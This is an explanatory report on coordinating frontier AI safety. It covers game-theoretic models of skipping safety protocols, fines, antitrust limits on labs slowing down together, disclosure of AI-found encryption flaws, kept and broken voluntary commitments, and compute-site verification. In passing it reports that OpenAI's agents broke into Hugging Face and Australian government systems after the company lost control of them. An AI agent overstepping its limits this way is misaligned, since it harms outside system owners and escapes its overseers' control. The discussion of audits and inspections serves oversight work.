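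The history of nuclear weapons partly supports each side. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and presented identical drafts in 1967. They had to offer other countries something in return, so the final treaty promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. Nearly every country eventually joined, which suggests that a rule written largely by two rivals can gain wide acceptance. But India rejected the treaty as discriminatory and later built nuclear weapons, and many members still complain that the nuclear powers have not disarmed.

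A similar bargain for AI might offer testing capacity and computing power in return for accepting common safety rules. The promise would have to specify amounts and dates, unlike the one on disarmament, because countries without frontier models would have little leverage once they had joined. The first countries to join could also publish their draft standards for comment and accept incident reports from outsiders from the beginning. They would need to pay for some of the experts who read those drafts, since Zambia's complaint in November was about resources and some ministries may not have the staff to respond.

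## Why might countries and companies hold back, and could compliance be checked?

Companies and governments can want a safety framework and still have reasons not to follow it. A developer that skips a test may take customers from a rival that runs it. A developer that reports a failure may provide evidence that is used against it in court, or show attackers a method they can use. Outsiders can easily check simple commitments, such as publishing a document on time, but to check the more important ones they would usually need access to models, logs or computing sites.

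### When does skipping the protocol pay?

Suppose two companies, A and B, have each promised to spend three months on a safety protocol before releasing a new model. The table shows what each company gains, in invented units.

| | B follows the protocol | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the protocol** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A skips it** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

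If B follows the protocol, A gets 3 by following it too and 4 by skipping it. If B skips it, A gets 0 by following it and 1 by skipping it. So A gains 1 by skipping the protocol whether or not B follows it, and the same is true for B. Both skip it and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both followed it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty solves the problem if the expected penalty is greater than 1. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, so a one-in-four chance of detection and a fine of 6 give 1.5. Skipping then brings 2.5 instead of 4 if B follows, and minus 0.5 instead of 1 if B skips, so following is better in both cases. With a fine of 2, the chance of detection would have to be above 50%.

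Some existing fines are far too small to deter highly profitable violations. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, so even if every violation were detected, the fine would deter only companies that expected to gain less than that. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If regulators detected one violation in four and always imposed the maximum, the company would pay an average of €150 million per violation.

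Now suppose skipping alone brings only 2, because an accident would hurt the company that skipped. If B follows, A gets 3 by following and 2 by skipping. If B skips, A still does better by skipping, getting 1 instead of 0. A should therefore do whatever it expects B to do. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

In a stag hunt, trust and information can be enough to sustain cooperation without fines. If A thinks B will follow with probability *p*, following is worth 3*p* on average and skipping is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Following is therefore better when *p* is above one half. Evidence that B is running its tests could persuade A to run its own, but a rumour that B has stopped could lead both to skip. A small penalty makes cooperation less fragile. If skipping carried an expected penalty of 0.5, the confidence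 A needs would fall from 50% to 25%.

### Which case is nearer the truth?

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, which slows it down. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely its system is to cause a disaster. Adding teams or hostility between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, giving the teams more information about each other's capabilities can also increase it, because two teams that know they are almost level can each see that a little less caution might win the race.

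This is consistent with the stag hunt, because information about who is ahead is different from information about who is following the rules. But a published evaluation can contain both. It shows that a company ran its tests, and it may also show a competitor how far behind it is. One compromise would be to tell competitors which tests a company has completed and give the scores only to evaluators.

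The length of the race matters too. Companies release models repeatedly, so B can punish A for skipping by skipping the next time. In the original example, A gains 1 by skipping once and then loses 2 in every later round if B never trusts it again. A should keep following as long as it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. The threat deters A only if B would find out and there is a next round. Han, Pereira and colleagues found in *To Regulate or Not* (2020) that when one developer can reach supremacy quickly, those who ignore safety tend to win, which harms society. They also found that regulation helps only under some conditions, so a rule that suits a short race may do harm in a long one.

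Statements by people in the industry are weak evidence of whether companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That fits both games, because following alone brings 0 in each. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom", and asked the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. They may sincerely prefer joint restraint, as in a stag hunt. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also encourage everyone to slow down, since it gains most when its rivals slow down and it doesn't.

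Companies' incentives to take precautions depend partly on who bears the harm from an accident. When OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and the Australian government, OpenAI suffered damage to its reputation and a lawsuit from California, but the owners of those systems were harmed too. When most of the harm falls on outsiders, a company that skips a precaution keeps most of the gain. This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by skipping precautions whatever the others do. By making companies pay for the harm they cause, liability can turn this into a stag hunt, in which each company prefers to take precautions if the others do. The risk of an accident large enough to ruin the company or its country has the same effect without a court, provided that the people in charge believe it could happen.

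Rival governments probably have a harder problem than companies, because a military advantage can matter more to them than money and no court can fine them. Still, a framework can change every number in the table. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists conditions that favour cooperation, including a smaller loss for a developer that acts responsibly while others don't. Governments could reduce that loss by buying only from companies that complete the protocol, which would raise the 0 in the table even if nobody detected violations.

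### Why risk information stays secret

Companies and governments have four main reasons to withhold information about risks. A report on a failed test may reveal trade secrets, such as the abilities of an unreleased model or how the company trained it. It may also create liability. California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on what the company told the state about losing control of its agents, which may make other companies more reluctant to report. Governments don't want adversaries to learn which of their systems are vulnerable. Finally, a detailed report can help people carry out an attack they would not have discovered themselves.

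These reasons don't justify the same amount of secrecy. A company can remove its training methods from a report and still warn the victim. Fear of a lawsuit is a poor reason to leave a hospital's network exposed. The danger of teaching others how to carry out an attack is a much better reason for silence, though it usually ends once people have repaired the flaw. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason is the real one, because the company withholds the details they would need. An independent expert with permission to read the full report could at least check whether the redactions protect the public or only the company.

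### The dispute over encryption

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks its researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) could describe both in detail because neither affected any system in use.

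Later findings were more sensitive. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods, explain how they found the flaws or give exact dates. According to the statement, the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers as well.

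The official warnings on 2 December were hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American secrets and breaks foreign codes, called the discoveries "a significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. However, a bank deciding how much to spend on new encryption needs to know roughly how far off it is.

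The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had gone further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. A small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that Google had also reported progress, that private talks had been going on since the summer, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. The NSA has disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

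Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, accepts secrecy about the findings but not a slowdown (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports responsible disclosure, especially when people need time to fix their systems. But she argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though many cryptographers without such a commercial interest would make the same argument.

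The strongest reason for a pause is that an attack nobody has worked out can't be stolen. How much a pause achieves depends on how soon someone else would find the same flaw. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too and supports Goldwasser's argument. If a pause delayed rivals by six months, it would help organisations that replaced their encryption in that time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, but the US government's previous target for its own systems was 2035.

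The dispute also shows how to warn people without teaching them the attack. Organisations can move to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. This works only because a replacement already exists, and a flaw in an AI model may have no such remedy. The handling was less satisfactory for other countries, since the companies' statement mentions reports only to the US government, although foreign banks and hospitals rely on much of the same cryptography. A foreign government might also wonder whether an agency that breaks codes would always want a flaw repaired. A clearinghouse with several access levels could send the warning more widely, but each additional government that received the attack method would be another potential attacker.

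### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law limits what companies may agree with one another, even if they would all rather follow a protocol together. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly, which would reduce what subscribers get for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

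According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the evidence in the complaint consists largely of the essay, the other executives' public replies and the employees' statement from July. The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves on "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation. A court would first have to decide whether public expressions of support amount to an agreement, since none of the executives had promised to delay a particular model by a particular time.

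Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver. Three days after the essay, OpenAI was working on safety steps with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

An antitrust exemption from Congress looks unlikely. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports one attempt, but the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask both for regulation and for permission to jointly limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust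 Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration accused the companies of seeking a broad exemption to protect themselves from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because the leading companies would keep their lead if everyone slowed down together.

Most antitrust experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. Several suggest that companies describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department or the FTC and ask for an opinion before acting. One expert cites a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court rejected safety as a justification for suppressing competition. AI companies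 that agreed to delay their models would have to explain why their case was different.

Much of a safety framework does not involve such an agreement. Courts generally weigh the benefits of a common testing method against any harm to competition, and American regulators said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The legal risk rises as companies move from agreeing how to test a model to agreeing when to release it.

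Governments should write any rule that limits the pace of development. Companies may lobby for such a rule and must obey it once it exists. By November 2026, Amodei was proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, alongside steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

### Have companies kept earlier promises?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, covering safety tests before release, security and public trust. Apple joined in 2024. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed scoring scheme to rate each company on public evidence that it had kept the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

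A zero means Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, not that the company had no security. Companies have good reasons to hide some details of how they protect their weights, but they could have asked an outside auditor to confirm that protections existed. A high score also shows disclosure more than safety. OpenAI came first in this study, and the following year its agents broke into Hugging Face.

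The wording of the commitments made them harder to assess. The first seven companies promised to apply them to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. The eight that joined in September 2023 promised to apply them to models more powerful than each company's own most advanced model. Two companies could therefore release equally capable models, but the commitments might require only one to test its model.

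Later assessments of the Seoul promises were also unfavorable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework combining the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%. These scores measure the quality of the written frameworks, so a company could score badly and still follow its framework. The Future of Life Institute's broader index of December 2025, based on grades from a panel of experts, gave no company better than a C+.

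Two disputes show why it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published safety information only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and the politicians could not prove otherwise because the commitments set no deadline for publication. OpenAI made a more precise promise in 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling highly capable AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that, according to people familiar with the work, the research team never received anything close to that. Although the pledge included a measurable figure, only OpenAI had the records needed to check it.

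### What could outsiders check?

Outsiders could use four kinds of check, which differ in what they can show and how much a company must reveal.

| Check | What it could show | What it would miss | How intrusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether a company has a framework and reports on time | Whether the documents are accurate or complete | Hardly |
| Independent evaluations | What a model can do, and how well its safeguards hold | Other versions, and abilities the testers failed to find | Moderately, since testers need access to the model, sometimes without its filters |
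| Audits | Whether staff followed the procedures | Events nobody recorded | Very, since auditors read internal logs and interview staff |
| Checks on large computing sites | Whether a company is training a large model it has not declared | What the model can do, and risks from smaller models | From slightly, for usage reports, to very, for inspections |

Different checks on compliance are much stronger together than separately. Suppose every developer promised not to train a model above a certain size without telling its government. Published documents would show only what a company admitted. Testers could not evaluate a model they had never heard of, and an auditor might find it only if the company had kept honest records. A check on the computing site could reveal the undeclared training, but someone would then have to test the model to learn whether it was dangerous.

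Companies and governments both fear that the more intrusive checks will let an inspector learn too much. Technical methods can reduce this problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a small cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with undeclared training. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work. If 10% of the chips at a site are doing undeclared work, and each of those would fail to respond, an auditor who tests 30 chips has a 96% chance of finding at least one. A missed response can have an innocent cause, so the auditor should ask for an explanation before making an accusation.

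VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, American companies already accept intrusive inspection by their own government. But other countries get little reassurance from checks they can't see, and China has no reason to assume that the NSA would report an American violation.

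### Proposals modelled on the nuclear agency and treaty

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes connecting such national checks through a system modelled on nuclear controls, which combine IAEA inspections with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's limits on who may have nuclear weapons. Under the proposal, governments would first tighten national rules in four areas.

1. *Before training*, companies would tell the government about the largest planned training runs, and later submit evidence that each run was acceptably safe. Regulators might eventually have to approve it.
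2. *Security* requirements for protecting a model's weights would become stricter as models became more capable.
3. *Data centres* would provide usage reports, and inspectors could later visit.
4. *Before release*, independent evaluators would test the model, and regulators could demand more tests or safeguards.

An International AI Agency would then help countries align their rules and check that each country enforced them. It could grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, starting with joint evaluations and later adding trial inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and wider access to the technology's benefits. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries an incentive to comply, because they could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their rules. Governments would keep a register of these chips and audit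 their locations.

The plan's main advantage is that frontier training needs huge, visible sites and chips from very few suppliers. According to Belfield, many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods that governments control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. Cutting off chips would also be a much larger penalty than most fines. For a country that depends on imports, that penalty could easily exceed the 1 in the example.

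Withholding chips would have less effect on the two countries that matter most. The United States controls much of the supply, so nobody could easily deny it chips, and China makes some of its own and already faces American export controls. Both would need other reasons to join. American policy has also moved away from Belfield's starting point, since President Trump in January 2025 revoked the executive order that introduced federal reporting on large training runs.

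The plan also assumes that the most dangerous models will continue to need the most computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms or training across many sites changed this. Developers have since made large gains by improving models after their initial training and letting them reason for longer. A threshold based on the computing power used in initial training captures these gains poorly. Checks on computing sites would still be useful for the largest projects but could not replace evaluations.

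Nuclear inspection took decades to develop and had a serious early failure. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking the material it had declared. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that lets inspectors ask for more information and visit places a country has not declared as nuclear sites. An AI agency that could inspect only declared data centres would have the same weakness, and its members would have to decide whether to let foreign inspectors enter a site on suspicion.
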